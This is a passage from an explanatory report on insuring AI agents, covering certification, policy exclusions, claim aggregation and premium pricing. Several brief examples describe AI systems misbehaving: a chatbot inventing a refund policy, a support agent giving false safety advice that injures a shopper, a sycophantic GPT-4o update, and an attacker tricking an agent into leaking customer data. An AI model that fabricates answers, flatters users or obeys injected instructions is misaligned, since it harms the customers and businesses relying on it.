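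Frequent revision keeps the standard current but makes certificates harder to compare. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, detected on 27 August that the coding tool Cursor had begun listing an AIUC-1 certificate. Certification can take longer than the six weeks between the July release and that date, so Cursor's auditors may not have applied the new requirements for code. A customer would need to check which release is named on the certificate.

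### What ElevenLabs disclosed about its insurance

ElevenLabs announced its certificate and insurance policy on 11 February 2026. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* reports the company's claim to be the first with an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. Besides the test figures, the announcement gives one example of an insurable loss, an agent giving a customer incorrect information.

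ElevenLabs leaves out almost everything a buyer would need to judge the insurance cover. It refers to "leading insurers" without naming them, gives no limit, deductible, premium or exclusions, and doesn't say whether many complaints about one fault would count as a single claim.

It is also unclear who can collect on the policy. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that it covers the actions of agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy. If one of these agents quotes a retailer's shoppers the wrong price, the retailer may be able to claim directly, or it may first have to show that ElevenLabs is liable.

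The limit matters because ElevenLabs says it has more than three million agents on its platform. Even a $50 million limit, the highest that Trout and colleagues report for specialist AI policies, would come to less than $17 per agent if one fault affected them all. Few faults would do that, but a customer can't assess the risk without the policy wording.

The certificate doesn't automatically cover every agent that customers build. Customers add their own instructions, data and tools, and have to finish certification themselves. ElevenLabs says one customer did so in four weeks for an agent that answers questions about property. AIUC likewise writes in its advice to financial regulators that a provider's certificate doesn't by itself show that a customer has configured and controlled its own system properly.

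### Underwriters Laboratories and the limits of the comparison

Property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894, when electrical equipment was causing a new kind of fire. UL wrote safety standards and tested products against them, and manufacturers could display its mark on products that passed. No law required the mark, but insurers came to treat it as a sign that a product was insurable. Retailers and wholesale buyers began to look for it too, so products without it could be hard to sell.

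Legal force came later and mostly indirectly. Electrical codes in the United States, Canada and Mexico now require certain products to be certified by an approved body such as UL. The National Fire Protection Association, which insurers also helped create, drafts the American code, and governments adopt it as they do building codes. Courts and regulators have also referred to UL's standards.

Trout and colleagues give the example of a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking in a circuit. UL investigated the technology in 1995 and introduced a standard for it in late 1996, and the American electrical code required it in 1999. Government engineers estimated that the device could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Home fires involving electrical failures fell by roughly 27 per cent, from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. Wiring, appliances and housing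 also changed over that period, so the whole decline can't be attributed to the device.

AI agents have barely begun to follow this path. Trout and colleagues are still urging insurers to reward companies that adopt a robust standard, and reinsurers to require the insurers they cover to consider standards. AIUC-1 certification is still far from a requirement for selling an agent.

The comparison also fails because software changes quickly. A manufacturer can keep making the same toaster for years after UL tests it, and it will work in much the same way in every kitchen. The customer-service company may change its agent's model or instructions within weeks, and each retailer connects the agent to different systems. Unlike electrical hazards, attackers also adapt to new defences.

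Writing an AI standard into law would therefore be risky. The sparking device took about four years to go from investigation to code, which is quick for a building rule. AIUC-1 is revised quarterly, so it would change 16 times in that period, and a law that named one release would soon require outdated tests. Trout and colleagues describe an alternative in which governments license independent verification organisations to certify products against standards they write themselves. A certified company would get some legal protection, and the government could revoke a verifier's licence. The standard could then change without a new law, but the government would need someone who could recognise a bad standard.

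### Whether certified agents cause fewer losses

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of losses from certified and uncertified agents, so the available evidence is indirect. Testers find weaknesses and companies repair them, which should prevent some losses, but a count of tests like the one ElevenLabs published doesn't show how many losses were prevented. AIUC itself writes that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety.

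Simply comparing claims from certified and uncertified companies could make certification look more or less effective than it is. Careful companies may be more likely to seek a certificate, so their agents might have caused fewer losses anyway. But customers may demand certificates mainly for agents that handle money or sensitive data, where errors are expensive. An insurer would have to compare companies with similar agents, uses and numbers of conversations.

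The study would also need many companies. Suppose 5 per cent of uncertified companies make an AI-related claim each year and certification halves that rate. A study would need about 900 companies in each group for a year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With 50 in each group, the uncertified companies would average only two or three claims in total and the certified companies one or two.

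Insurers could start by studying whether agents with better test scores go on to cause fewer losses. They could do this among certified agents alone, by comparing each agent's quarterly results with its later claims. If scores did not predict claims, insurers would have little reason to base prices on them, and AIUC would know it had to change the tests.

Insurers also have reason to check because, if many of them rely on the same standard and its tests miss a serious weakness, all their certified policyholders could be vulnerable at once. AIUC warns in its own filing that relying heavily on a few testing methods could create "correlated false confidence". Because AIUC runs the tests and sells the insurance, it is well placed to publish how many agents failed at first, what their developers changed, and how many claims followed per million conversations.

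## Deciding which AI losses an insurance policy covers

A certificate may help the forty-person company buy insurance, but the policy's wording determines whether the insurer pays for a particular loss. Most companies hold several policies, each covering different kinds of claim, and an AI error can fall under two of them or none.

### Reading a company's policies

The insuring agreement describes the losses the insurer promises to pay. The definitions and exclusions narrow that promise, and the limits cap it. Endorsements, which are pages added to change the standard text, can override any of these. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, recommends reading all the parts together because an insurer can stop covering AI losses by narrowing a definition, without adding anything that looks like an AI exclusion.

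| Policy | What it mainly covers | An AI loss it might cover | A common gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation | A chatbot falsely calls someone a thief | Purely financial losses |
| Professional liability, including technology errors and omissions | Financial losses from negligent work or faulty technology | An agent misprices a retailer's goods | Bodily injury |
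| Cyber | Data breaches and other security incidents | An attacker tricks an agent into leaking customers' data | Wrong answers where nobody broke in |
| Directors' and officers' liability | Claims over how managers ran the company or what they told investors | Shareholders sue because the company exaggerated its AI | Errors in the company's services to customers |
| Stand-alone AI | The AI losses that it names | A customer relies on a false answer and loses money | AI losses that it doesn't name |

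Fenwick points out that cover usually depends on the legal claim, not the technology. If a hiring tool rejects women unfairly, their discrimination claim falls under employment practices insurance. If the same tool crashes and the employer sues its maker, that claim falls under the maker's technology insurance.

Coverage also depends on when the injury happens or when the claim is made. An occurrence policy covers injuries that happen while it is in force, even if the lawsuit comes later. A claims-made policy covers claims that someone first makes while it is in force. Suppose a company's AI agent gives bad advice that injures a shopper in November 2026, the insurer adds an AI exclusion when the policy renews in January 2027, and the shopper sues that March. With occurrence cover, the company can still claim on its 2026 policy. With claims-made cover, it normally has to claim on the 2027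 policy, which excludes the loss.

### Silent coverage and the example of cyber risk

Silent coverage is when a policy covers AI losses without mentioning AI. For example, a general liability policy may cover an injury from a chatbot's bad advice, just as it would cover an injury from a wet floor, because nothing in it excludes chatbots.

Trout and colleagues list four problems with this. Insurers collect no extra premium if AI makes losses larger or more frequent. Neither the insurer nor the policyholder knows what a court will decide. Insurers can't tell how much AI risk they hold. They also learn little from AI losses, which are scattered across cyber, professional and general liability claims.

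Policyholders can't rely on "silent" coverage from policies that don't mention AI. Insurance Journal's *Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026) reports that a Delaware judge freed Meta's general liability insurers from defending it against thousands of lawsuits over harm to children. Such policies cover accidents, and the judge found that the lawsuits described deliberate acts. According to Shumaker's *The New AI Coverage Fight*, insurers may similarly argue that an injury was no accident because the company chose to deploy the AI.

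The law firm Barnes & Thornburg questions the ruling because companies design all their products intentionally. A company whose AI agent makes an error nobody intended also seems to have a better case for coverage than Meta, which intended its design to hold users' attention, but the company might have to go to court to find out whether it is covered.

Insurers faced the same problem about twenty years ago, when they realised that ordinary policies were covering hacking and data breaches that nobody had priced. *Arising Out of AI* (Lyons, 2026) recounts how they added exclusions and sold separate cyber insurance. Trout and colleagues write that courts spent years interpreting ambiguous terms, mostly in property policies, and that insurers still define "cyber event" in different ways.

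Insurers are moving faster this time, partly because lawsuits are increasing. The broker Gallagher counted about eleven times as many AI-related lawsuits in 2025 as in 2021, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Insurers also worry that a single AI error can be repeated many times. Lyons describes a badly calibrated AI camera on a production line that approves an entire defective batch, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one.

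Replacement cover was easier to find for cyber risk than for AI. Companies could already buy separate cyber insurance when insurers revised the standard general liability forms, according to Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. In August 2026, Rosanes found no equivalent AI product from "admitted" (state-licensed) insurers, so companies had to look to specialist markets.

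### The January 2026 endorsements

The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, provides the forms that most American general liability insurers build on. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces the wording.

| Form | What it removes when the loss arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury and property damage (Coverage A), and personal and advertising injury (Coverage B) |
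| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under a separate policy section for products sold and work completed |

All three define generative AI as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses. They list text, images, audio, video and code only as examples. A customer-service agent clearly fits. Lyons's factory camera may not, since it only accepts or rejects products, although an insurer could argue that "reject" is a response. Trout and colleagues consider the definition workable for an exclusion, but object that it treats a program that drafts text for a person the same as an agent that acts by itself.

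The phrase "arising out of" usually requires only a loose causal connection between AI and the loss. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that the exclusion may apply when AI is only one contributing factor. If a builder uses AI for one calculation and a wall later collapses, the insurer could refuse the claim even though people did all the other work. The exclusion also doesn't specify whose AI it means, so an insurer might invoke it when the faulty calculation came from a subcontractor's software.

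American courts generally read exclusions narrowly and resolve genuine ambiguities in the policyholder's favour, which would help the builder. An insurer's duty to defend a lawsuit is also broader than its duty to pay damages, because any possibility of cover can trigger the duty to defend. If the lawsuit also blames poor concrete, the insurer may have to pay the builder's lawyers until the court decides what caused the collapse. But as of July 2026, no leading case had shown how courts would read the new exclusions.

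### Wider exclusions and how far they have spread

The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a much broader "absolute" exclusion for directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability policies. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* prints it in full. The exclusion applies to claims arising from the use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity". It specifically includes promises "made by a chatbot or virtual customer service agent", so a professional liability policy with this exclusion would be little use to the forty-person company when its agent invents a refund policy.

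Berkley's definition of AI covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands* notes that a definition this broad can include tools that businesses have used for years. Berkley's exclusion also applies to claims that a company failed to recognise someone else's AI-generated content, such as when an accountant pays a convincing fake invoice.

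State regulators approved more than 80 per cent of requests to exclude AI losses from general liability policies, with the most approvals in Florida, Connecticut and Maryland, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, which cites reporting by The Information. Approval lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't require it to.

No public count of the affected policies appears to exist. The best available figures come from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, which found 4,078 state filing records for generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were already in force. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) cites the second figure, but that figure counts filings, not policies. An insurer that files one form in 40 states could account for 40 records, whether it adds the form to ten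 policies or ten thousand. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the standard exclusions, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October 2026 that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) also quotes his colleague Nick Studer, who said it would be "impossible to unbundle" AI from the other causes of many losses. Marsh represents insurance buyers, so it has a commercial reason to oppose such exclusions. Its argument is persuasive when a loss has several causes, as with a collapsed wall, but weaker when a chatbot's false answer leads directly to an injury.

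Lam defends exclusions by arguing that underwriters who can't exclude a risk they don't understand "might just walk away" from the customer. A builder may prefer a policy without AI cover to no policy. Competition could also limit exclusions, since a builder can move to an insurer that doesn't insist on one. Some British insurers expressly state what AI cover they provide, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*, while American insurers remain focused on exclusions.

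### AI cover on sale in late 2026

Affirmative coverage names AI losses and states what is insured. Companies can buy it in three main forms.

| Form | What triggers payment | Limit | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement to an existing policy | An event it names, such as fraud using a fake video of an executive | Often a sub-limit, a lower cap within the main limit | Every AI loss it doesn't name |
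| Stand-alone liability policy | A claim over, for example, a false answer, leaked data or copied material | Up to $50 million | Some types of company, or failures of the underlying model |
| Performance guarantee | Measured accuracy falls below an agreed level | Set in each contract | One disastrous answer from a system that is accurate on average |

*Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' association Big I, describes a claims-made policy that Testudo planned to launch in late 2025. Testudo is a startup that sells policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's of London. The policy would cover financial loss, defamation, intellectual property claims, data disclosure, property damage and bodily injury resulting from AI outputs. But Testudo intended to insure businesses that use vendors' AI, not the vendors themselves, so the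 retailer could apply but the forty-person company could not.

Insurers also have to decide whether to cover failures of the underlying model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together supply more than 80 per cent of the models that businesses rent through APIs, so one defect could produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once, a danger known as accumulation risk. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude outages, hallucinations and other losses that originate in the rented model until they can handle those losses separately.

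That carve-out could exclude most of what the forty-person company wanted to insure. Its agent's false answers come from a rented model, but the company's own instructions, search tool and product data also influence them. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that without good logs, it is often impossible to tell a model's hallucination from a mistake in the company's set-up. A narrower carve-out might exclude a model failure only if it affects many of the provider's customers within a few days. That would limit the insurer's accumulation risk and still cover an isolated false answer.

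### One false answer about a camping stove

Suppose a shopper asks a retailer's support agent whether a camping stove is safe to use inside a tent. The manual forbids it, but the agent says it is fine with the flap open. The shopper suffers carbon monoxide poisoning and sues both the retailer and the forty-person company for $600,000. The table gives the likely result under typical wordings, though a real policy's details could change it.

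| Policy | The retailer | The forty-person company |
|---|---|---|
| General liability with no AI exclusion | Probably covered | Possibly covered, but the insurer may cite an exclusion for professional services |
| General liability with CG 40 47 | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| General liability with CG 40 48 | Probably covered, since the form leaves bodily injury cover alone | Same as with no AI exclusion |
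| Technology errors and omissions | Unlikely to hold this policy | Covers this kind of error, but often excludes bodily injury |
| Cyber | Probably not covered, as there was no security incident | Probably not covered |
| Directors' and officers' liability | Not covered, though a later shareholder lawsuit might be | Not covered, with the same exception |
| Testudo's planned AI policy | Covered, up to the limit | Not eligible |

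The forty-person company could therefore pay for general liability, technology and cyber insurance and still have no cover for this injury. The general liability insurer would refuse the claim because AI was involved, and the technology insurer would refuse it because somebody was hurt. Fenwick calls this "gap risk". The company could ask its technology insurer to add cover for bodily injury caused by the agent's advice, or ask its general liability insurer to use CG 40 48 instead of CG 40 47.

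The retailer's lawyers would look for causes other than AI. If the retailer had also left the manufacturer's warning off its product page, the shopper could have a separate complaint about that, and the general liability insurer might have to defend the lawsuit. The retailer might also try to recover its costs from the forty-person company. Saxe Doernberger & Vita's *Beyond Privacy and Regulation* notes that AI lawsuits can involve several companies along the supply chain, whose separate insurers may then argue over which of them should pay.

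### One claim or 400

Suppose a single wrong entry in a product database leads the agent to give 400 customers the same false safety advice. Each has a valid claim for $50,000, so the total loss is $20 million. The company's insurance covers these claims, with a deductible of $25,000 per claim and limits of $5 million per claim and $10 million per year.

| How the policy counts the claims | The insurer pays | The company pays |
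|---|---|---|
| 400 separate claims | 400 × ($50,000 − $25,000) = $10 million | $10 million |
| One claim | $20 million − $25,000, capped at $5 million | $15 million |

The answer depends on the aggregation clause, which defines when several losses count as one. Many clauses group "related" or "repeated" acts together. The insurer would point to the single database entry, while the company would point to 400 conversations with 400 people about different products. After the attacks on the World Trade Center, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the two towers counted as one event or two.

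Counting the losses together can also favour the company. If 100 claims were counted separately, the company would bear 100 deductibles and the insurer would pay $2.5 million. If they were counted as one claim, the company would bear a single deductible and the insurer would pay $4.975 million. In this example, the company does better with one combined claim when fewer than 200 customers are injured, and with separate claims when more than 200 are.

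Combining claims can also move later ones into an earlier policy year. In a dispute involving the drug company Alexion, a court found that a government subpoena and a later shareholder lawsuit were related, National Law Review reports. That finding limited cover to the earlier policy period and a single policy limit. An AI company could face the same problem if complaints about one fault begin in December and continue into the spring.

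Older tests for what counts as one event rely on when and where the losses happened, so they help little when an agent talks to customers in many places at once. Trout and colleagues suggest that the policy state in advance what links AI losses, for example whether similar false answers from one bad dataset count as a single loss. The company should work through a few examples with its broker before signing, because it can't know whether it will have 100 claims or 400.

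### When exclusions change what companies do

An exclusion can change how a company uses AI only if the company knows about it. Most companies have not bought AI policies, and many have lost AI cover without knowing it, according to Erin Kenneally in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026). Her company, DLTASKOP, aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk. A retailer that learns of the CG 40 47 exclusion only after an injury will have had no reason before then to supervise its agent more closely.

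A retailer that reads its renewal documents might switch the agent off or stop it answering safety questions. Business partners can add to the pressure. Gallagher warns builders that the exclusion could put them in breach of contracts or affect their eligibility for public projects. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60 per cent of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of possible errors. The survey doesn't show how many would have gone ahead with better insurance.

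A total exclusion is crude, however, because a retailer that tests its agent every week loses the same cover as one that never tests it. An exclusion with an exception gives better guidance. For example, the insurer could cover the agent's safety advice if the agent only quotes the manufacturer's manual and passes all other safety questions to a person. That rule would probably have prevented the injury in the tent, and the retailer would have a financial reason to follow it.

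Exclusions can also lead companies to buy separate AI cover. The head of AI insurance at Munich Re expects "repurchase demand" from companies that want to replace the cover they lost. The new insurer can require tests, logs or a certificate before it offers cover, but it may not ask for much. Testudo promised customers that they would not face invasive, time-consuming audits, which makes its policy easier to buy but gives it less influence over how they run their AI.

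Fenwick suggests that a company's captive insurer could pay for AI losses that ordinary policies exclude. The parent company then bears the cost of its own mistakes, so it has good reason to prevent them. This option is mainly for large companies, since few with forty employees could afford it.

If a company has little money and can't find or afford replacement cover, an exclusion may leave victims without compensation. Suppose the forty-person company has $1 million and a court orders it to pay an injured shopper $3 million. A $5 million policy that covered the injury would pay almost all of the $3 million, and the company would pay the deductible. With an AI exclusion, the shopper would receive at most $1 million and the company would probably fail. The insurer would save nearly $3 million, but the shopper would lose at least $2 million of the award.

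Before it signs up for the agent, the retailer can reduce this danger by asking to see the policy's endorsements and requiring cover that expressly includes bodily injury from the agent's answers.

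## Setting the premium when there is little loss history

Once the forty-person company and an insurer have agreed which losses a policy covers, the insurer has to set a price. A car insurer would start from millions of past claims, but no record of closed claims exists yet for AI agents, according to *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026). The underwriter has to work instead from the company's answers, test results and the cost of similar mistakes by people.

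Even a good record would soon be out of date. Trout and colleagues cite an AIUC analysis in which public AI incidents grew about 100 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, while usage grew about 350 per cent a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by roughly 80 per cent over the period, although Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy for firm conclusions. The worst incidents also became more expensive. In 2022 a chatbot invented a refund policy, and by 2025 a solar company was suing Google over false AI search results that it blamed for losing contracts worth tens of millions of dollars.

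### What the underwriter asks

Besides the usual questions about revenue and customers, the underwriter needs to know what the agent can do and who controls it.

| Subject | Questions | Why the answer affects the support agent's price |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Does the agent recommend actions or carry them out? | An agent that issues refunds can lose money before anyone notices |
| Permissions | What data can it read, and what can it change? | A $100 limit in the payment software caps each wrong refund |
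| Human review | When does a person step in, and how often do they overrule the agent? | A reviewer who has approved 5,000 refunds in a row may not be reading them |
| Change control | Who approves a new model, and can the company restore the old one? | A quick reversal limits how many shoppers a bad update reaches |
| Logs | Does the company record conversations, tool use and near misses? | Without logs, nobody may be able to establish what caused a claim |
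| Staff competence | Who manages AI risk, and what authority and experience do they have? | Somebody has to be able to switch the agent off on a Sunday |

Trout and colleagues think the questions about staff may be among the most useful. They suggest finding out whether staff know practices such as the "rule of two". Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of three risky abilities: reading untrusted input, seeing private data, and communicating externally or making important changes. The support agent has all three, because it reads strangers' messages, looks up their orders and issues refunds. An underwriter might still accept it if separate software enforces the refund limit and shows the agent only the logged-in shopper's orders.

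### Why an annual questionnaire fails

Applicants often answer questionnaires incorrectly because they misunderstand a question or want a lower price. Correct answers also go out of date quickly. If a company changes its AI agent every month, its January answers describe only the first of that year's twelve versions. If it answered "yes" to a question about human review, that could remain technically true even after reviewers go from checking every large refund to checking one in fifty.

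Questionnaires written for cyber insurance also cover the wrong controls. Erin Kenneally told Hinton that she had examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents and found that standard cyber controls would not have helped in 329 of them and would have helped only partially in the other 28. Her company sells evidence to underwriters, and publicised incidents are not a random sample. But her argument clearly applies to refund errors, since a password check doesn't detect an authorised agent quoting the wrong policy.

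Cyber insurers now rely less on manual assessments and more on automated scans, which check an applicant's security from outside within minutes. Because an outside scan would reveal little about how an agent uses its private tools, Trout and colleagues propose repeated technical tests and, later, data feeds from cloud companies and model providers. A feed could show which model the company runs, whether it has turned off the provider's content filter, and which tools the agent calls. Summaries of the agent's output could also show that it had moved from customer support into giving financial advice. The company would have to let these suppliers share detailed information about its business, so it has reason to negotiate what the insurer may see and whether the insurer can use that information to refuse a claim.

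### The July 2026 pricing formula

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout and colleagues give a schematic formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation loading) / (1 − profit margin)

The table applies it to the support agent. All the values are illustrative, including the failure rate, which comes from the earlier test example.

| Term | Where the value comes from | Illustrative value |
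|---|---|---|
| Severity: the insurer's average payment per claim | Incident records, similar mistakes by people, and red teaming for the worst cases | $40,000 |
| Probability: the chance that a conversation leads to a claim | Performance tests, and an estimate of how many failures become claims | 3 per 10,000 × 0.5% |
| Exposure: how much the company uses the agent | Usage records | 2 million conversations a year |
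| System factor: features that affect risk | Judgement about safeguards, logs and staff | 0.85 |
| Sector factor: the setting in which the agent works | Claims and legal duties in that sector | 1.3 |
| Accumulation loading: the extra charge for accumulation risk | Disaster scenarios and judgement | 1.25 |
| Profit margin: the share of the premium left as profit | The insurer's own target | 15% |

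The agent makes 2,000,000 × 0.0003, or 600, costly failures a year. If 0.5 per cent of them become claims, the insurer expects 3 claims and pays $120,000. The premium is

($120,000 × 0.85 × 1.3 × 1.25) / (1 − 0.15) = $195,000

Of this, $132,600 is for expected claims after the system and sector adjustments, $33,150 is for accumulation risk and $29,250 is profit.

The failure rate is uncertain because the auditor found only 6 failures in 20,000 conversations. Applying the formula to the test's 95 per cent confidence interval gives a premium between about $72,000 and $424,000. An insurer that quotes near the bottom may lose money, while at the top, companies that know their agents are reliable may decline and leave it with the worst risks, a problem called adverse selection. A test ten times as large that found 60 failures would narrow the range to about $149,000 to $251,000.

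More testing would not improve the 0.5 per cent estimate, which depends on how many shoppers notice an error, how many retailers demand compensation, and how often the loss exceeds the deductible. If the true figure is 1 per cent, the premium doubles to $390,000. Retailers' complaint records are probably the best early evidence. After a year of insuring ten similar companies, the insurer would expect about 30 claims, and a count of 30 would give a 95 per cent interval of roughly 20 to 43.

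Insurers usually estimate exposure from a company's size or revenue, but two companies with equal revenue can use AI very differently. The illustrative premium is 9.75 cents per conversation. If the agent unexpectedly handled 3 million conversations, the formula would give $292,500, while a fixed-price policy would still bring in $195,000. The insurer could charge a deposit and adjust it at the end of the year. Conversations are a better measure here than tokens because a new model may write more tokens to answer the same question.

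An insurer can easily count a safeguard twice when it applies the system factor. If the auditor tested the agent with its fact-checking tool switched on, the failure rate already reflects that tool, and the company shouldn't get another 15 per cent off for it. A discount makes more sense for something the test didn't measure, such as staff who can stop a faulty agent within ten minutes. Similarly, if the $40,000 average already comes from retail claims, applying the sector factor counts the sector twice.

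### Expenses, capital and bad years

The formula has no term for the insurer's expenses. If commissions, taxes and administration take another 20 per cent of the premium, the divisor falls from 0.85 to 0.65 and the premium rises to $255,000.

It also leaves out the cost of capital, the money an insurer holds in case claims exceed its expectations. Suppose this policy requires $500,000 of capital, and shareholders want a return 8 percentage points higher than the money earns in safe bonds. That costs $40,000 a year, more than the $29,250 profit. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), which simulates companies adopting AI, includes these items in its premium. The premium starts from expected losses, a charge for severe losses and expenses, and uses a multiplier of 2.95 that also allows for capital costs. The multiplier is a modelling assumption, not a market price.

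Xu and colleagues add a charge for bad years explicitly:

premium = (1 + *θ*) × expected loss + *λ* × average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases

Here *θ* is a general loading and *λ* sets how heavily the insurer charges for bad outcomes. If the support agent's claims are independent and each cost $40,000, the worst 5 per cent of years average about seven claims, or $281,000. With *λ* at 0.1, the insurer would add about $28,000 to the premium.

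### When many policyholders share a model

Suppose an insurer can choose between two portfolios of 100 companies, where each failure costs $1 million. In the first portfolio, the failures are independent. In the second, all the companies rent the same model, so a faulty update could affect all of them.

| | Independent failures | Shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Each company's yearly chance of a failure of its own | 2% | 1% |
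| Yearly chance of a fault that hits all 100 | 0% | 1% |
| Expected claims per year | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected claims in a year without a shared fault | $2 million | $1 million |
| Funds needed to pay every claim in 99.5% of years | $6 million | $101 million |

The portfolio with the shared model looks better in 99 years out of 100. An insurer has a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without a shared fault, and might cut its prices after seeing so few claims. But the insurer needs $95 million more in available funds for this portfolio. Holding those funds costs $7.6 million a year at 8 percentage points, almost four times the expected claims of $2 million. The illustrative loading of 1.25 would add only $500,000, so it is reasonable only if the policies exclude or tightly cap losses from shared faults.

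Selling more policies doesn't solve this. With independent failures, the standard deviation of the average loss per company falls from $14,000 for 100 companies to $1,400 for 10,000. Xu and colleagues show that with a shared fault, the variance of that average never falls below

*q*(1 − *q*)(*S* − *I*)²

where *q* is the chance of the shared fault, *S* is the average loss per company when it happens, and *I* is the average loss when it doesn't. In this example the square root is about $99,500, five times the expected loss of $20,000 per company.

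The insurer can limit how much of its portfolio depends on each provider. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) models this approach for cloud outages. If the 100 companies were divided almost equally among three providers, each with its own 1 per cent chance of a fault, the insurer would need about $35 million instead of $101 million. Spreading the risk much further would be hard because three providers dominate the market. Many companies keep a second provider as a backup, but this helps less with false answers than with outages, because companies don't switch until they notice the problem.

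A model update can change many companies' products at once without any outside event. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable and withdrew the change about a week later, after users found the model sycophantic. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) points out that such a failure has no obvious scale of severity. It cites Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who says insurers may be able to absorb one customer's large loss but can't easily price a failure at a provider that hits many customers together.

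Trout and colleagues think accumulation risk is currently low or manageable through exclusions, but expect it to grow quickly. They also say nobody systematically tracks how many deployed agents depend on the same providers. Losses could also share other causes, such as a court ruling that expands liability, a cloud outage, or a vulnerability in a widely used tool. For now, an underwriter has little basis for choosing 1.25 over 1.5.

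### Safety discounts in nuclear and cyber insurance

Since 1957, nuclear insurers have priced risks with little loss history. In *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report for the US nuclear regulator, Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) write that underwriting judgement is still the main factor in setting premiums. Much of their account comes from American Nuclear Insurers, which sells the liability cover. Its underwriters compare each reactor's type, size, location, containment and operating history, then lower or raise the premium according to how the reactor's record compares with others. Trout and colleagues report that engineers' safety findings can change a nuclear premium by up to about 40 per cent. They cite Gudgel (2023), *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, which relates premiums to measures of reactor safety.

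Nuclear insurers also correct their prices afterwards. About 75 per cent of the standard premium goes into a reserve for claims, and the rest covers expenses, commissions, taxes and profit. After ten years the insurers refund part of the reserve, with the amount depending on the whole industry's claims. They returned 92 per cent of the reserve premiums paid in 2008, but about 22 per cent of those paid in 1989.

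An AI insurer that can't tell whether the right premium is $72,000 or $424,000 could charge close to the higher figure and refund some of it if claims stay low. Most startups couldn't wait ten years for a refund, so the insurer would need to pay it sooner. Basing refunds on the whole industry's claims would make careful companies pay for careless ones, unless the insurer also offered individual discounts, as nuclear insurers do.

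Cyber insurers gave discounts before they had much data. An early internet security policy from AIG in 1997 started at $2,500 a year, with 25 per cent off for companies that held a particular security certificate, according to getAbstract. Twenty years later, many policies had a simple flat rate, according to a study whose abstract Schneier (2017) reproduces in *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies*. Others based the premium on revenue or industry, and the more sophisticated ones also used answers about security controls. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers now routinely offer up to 25 per cent off for excellent security, including multi-factor authentication and reliable backups.

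A 25 per cent discount would save the support-agent company $48,750, more than the $20,000 a year it would pay for human approval of large refunds. But if that approval reduces claim costs by only 5 per cent, the insurer gives up far more in premium than it saves in claims. The discount reflects the insurer's belief about how well a control works, and in a new market that belief may rest on very little evidence.

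### Whether test scores predict claims

Test scores and claims are probably related, because an agent that promises fewer wrong refunds gives retailers fewer reasons to claim. The scores also describe the current system, whereas old claims may come from a model the company no longer uses. But nobody has yet shown how well the scores predict what insurers pay.

Xu and colleagues provide partial evidence. They scored 5,000 records of AI agents doing coding tasks, using features such as whether an action was irreversible. When they compared a failed task with a successful one, the score ranked the failed task as riskier about 64 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. A neural network did so about 68 per cent of the time. Both results concern failed tasks rather than insurance claims, and a failed task may cost nothing. The scoring may also need adjusting for other work. In coding,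 a lot of risky activity often accompanies failure, but a customer-service agent may fail because its rules stop it from acting.

In a simulated portfolio, Xu and colleagues cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 by basing prices on the customer, the task and the agent's actions instead of charging one price per product. A single price overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and undercharged some financial users by up to $55,000. This is a convincing reason to price these customers separately. The $569 figure is less convincing because Xu and colleagues calculated the losses with their own rules from the same kinds of information used to set the prices, and real claims would be harder to predict.

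Cyber insurance offers indirect evidence that careful underwriting is profitable. Trout and colleagues report that the best-performing quarter of large cyber insurers had loss ratios (claims divided by premiums) averaging 29 per cent below the market's. They attribute this to risk selection and security requirements as well as accurate pricing. However, they ranked the insurers by loss ratio, so luck alone would produce some gap. An insurer can also lower its ratio by charging higher premiums.

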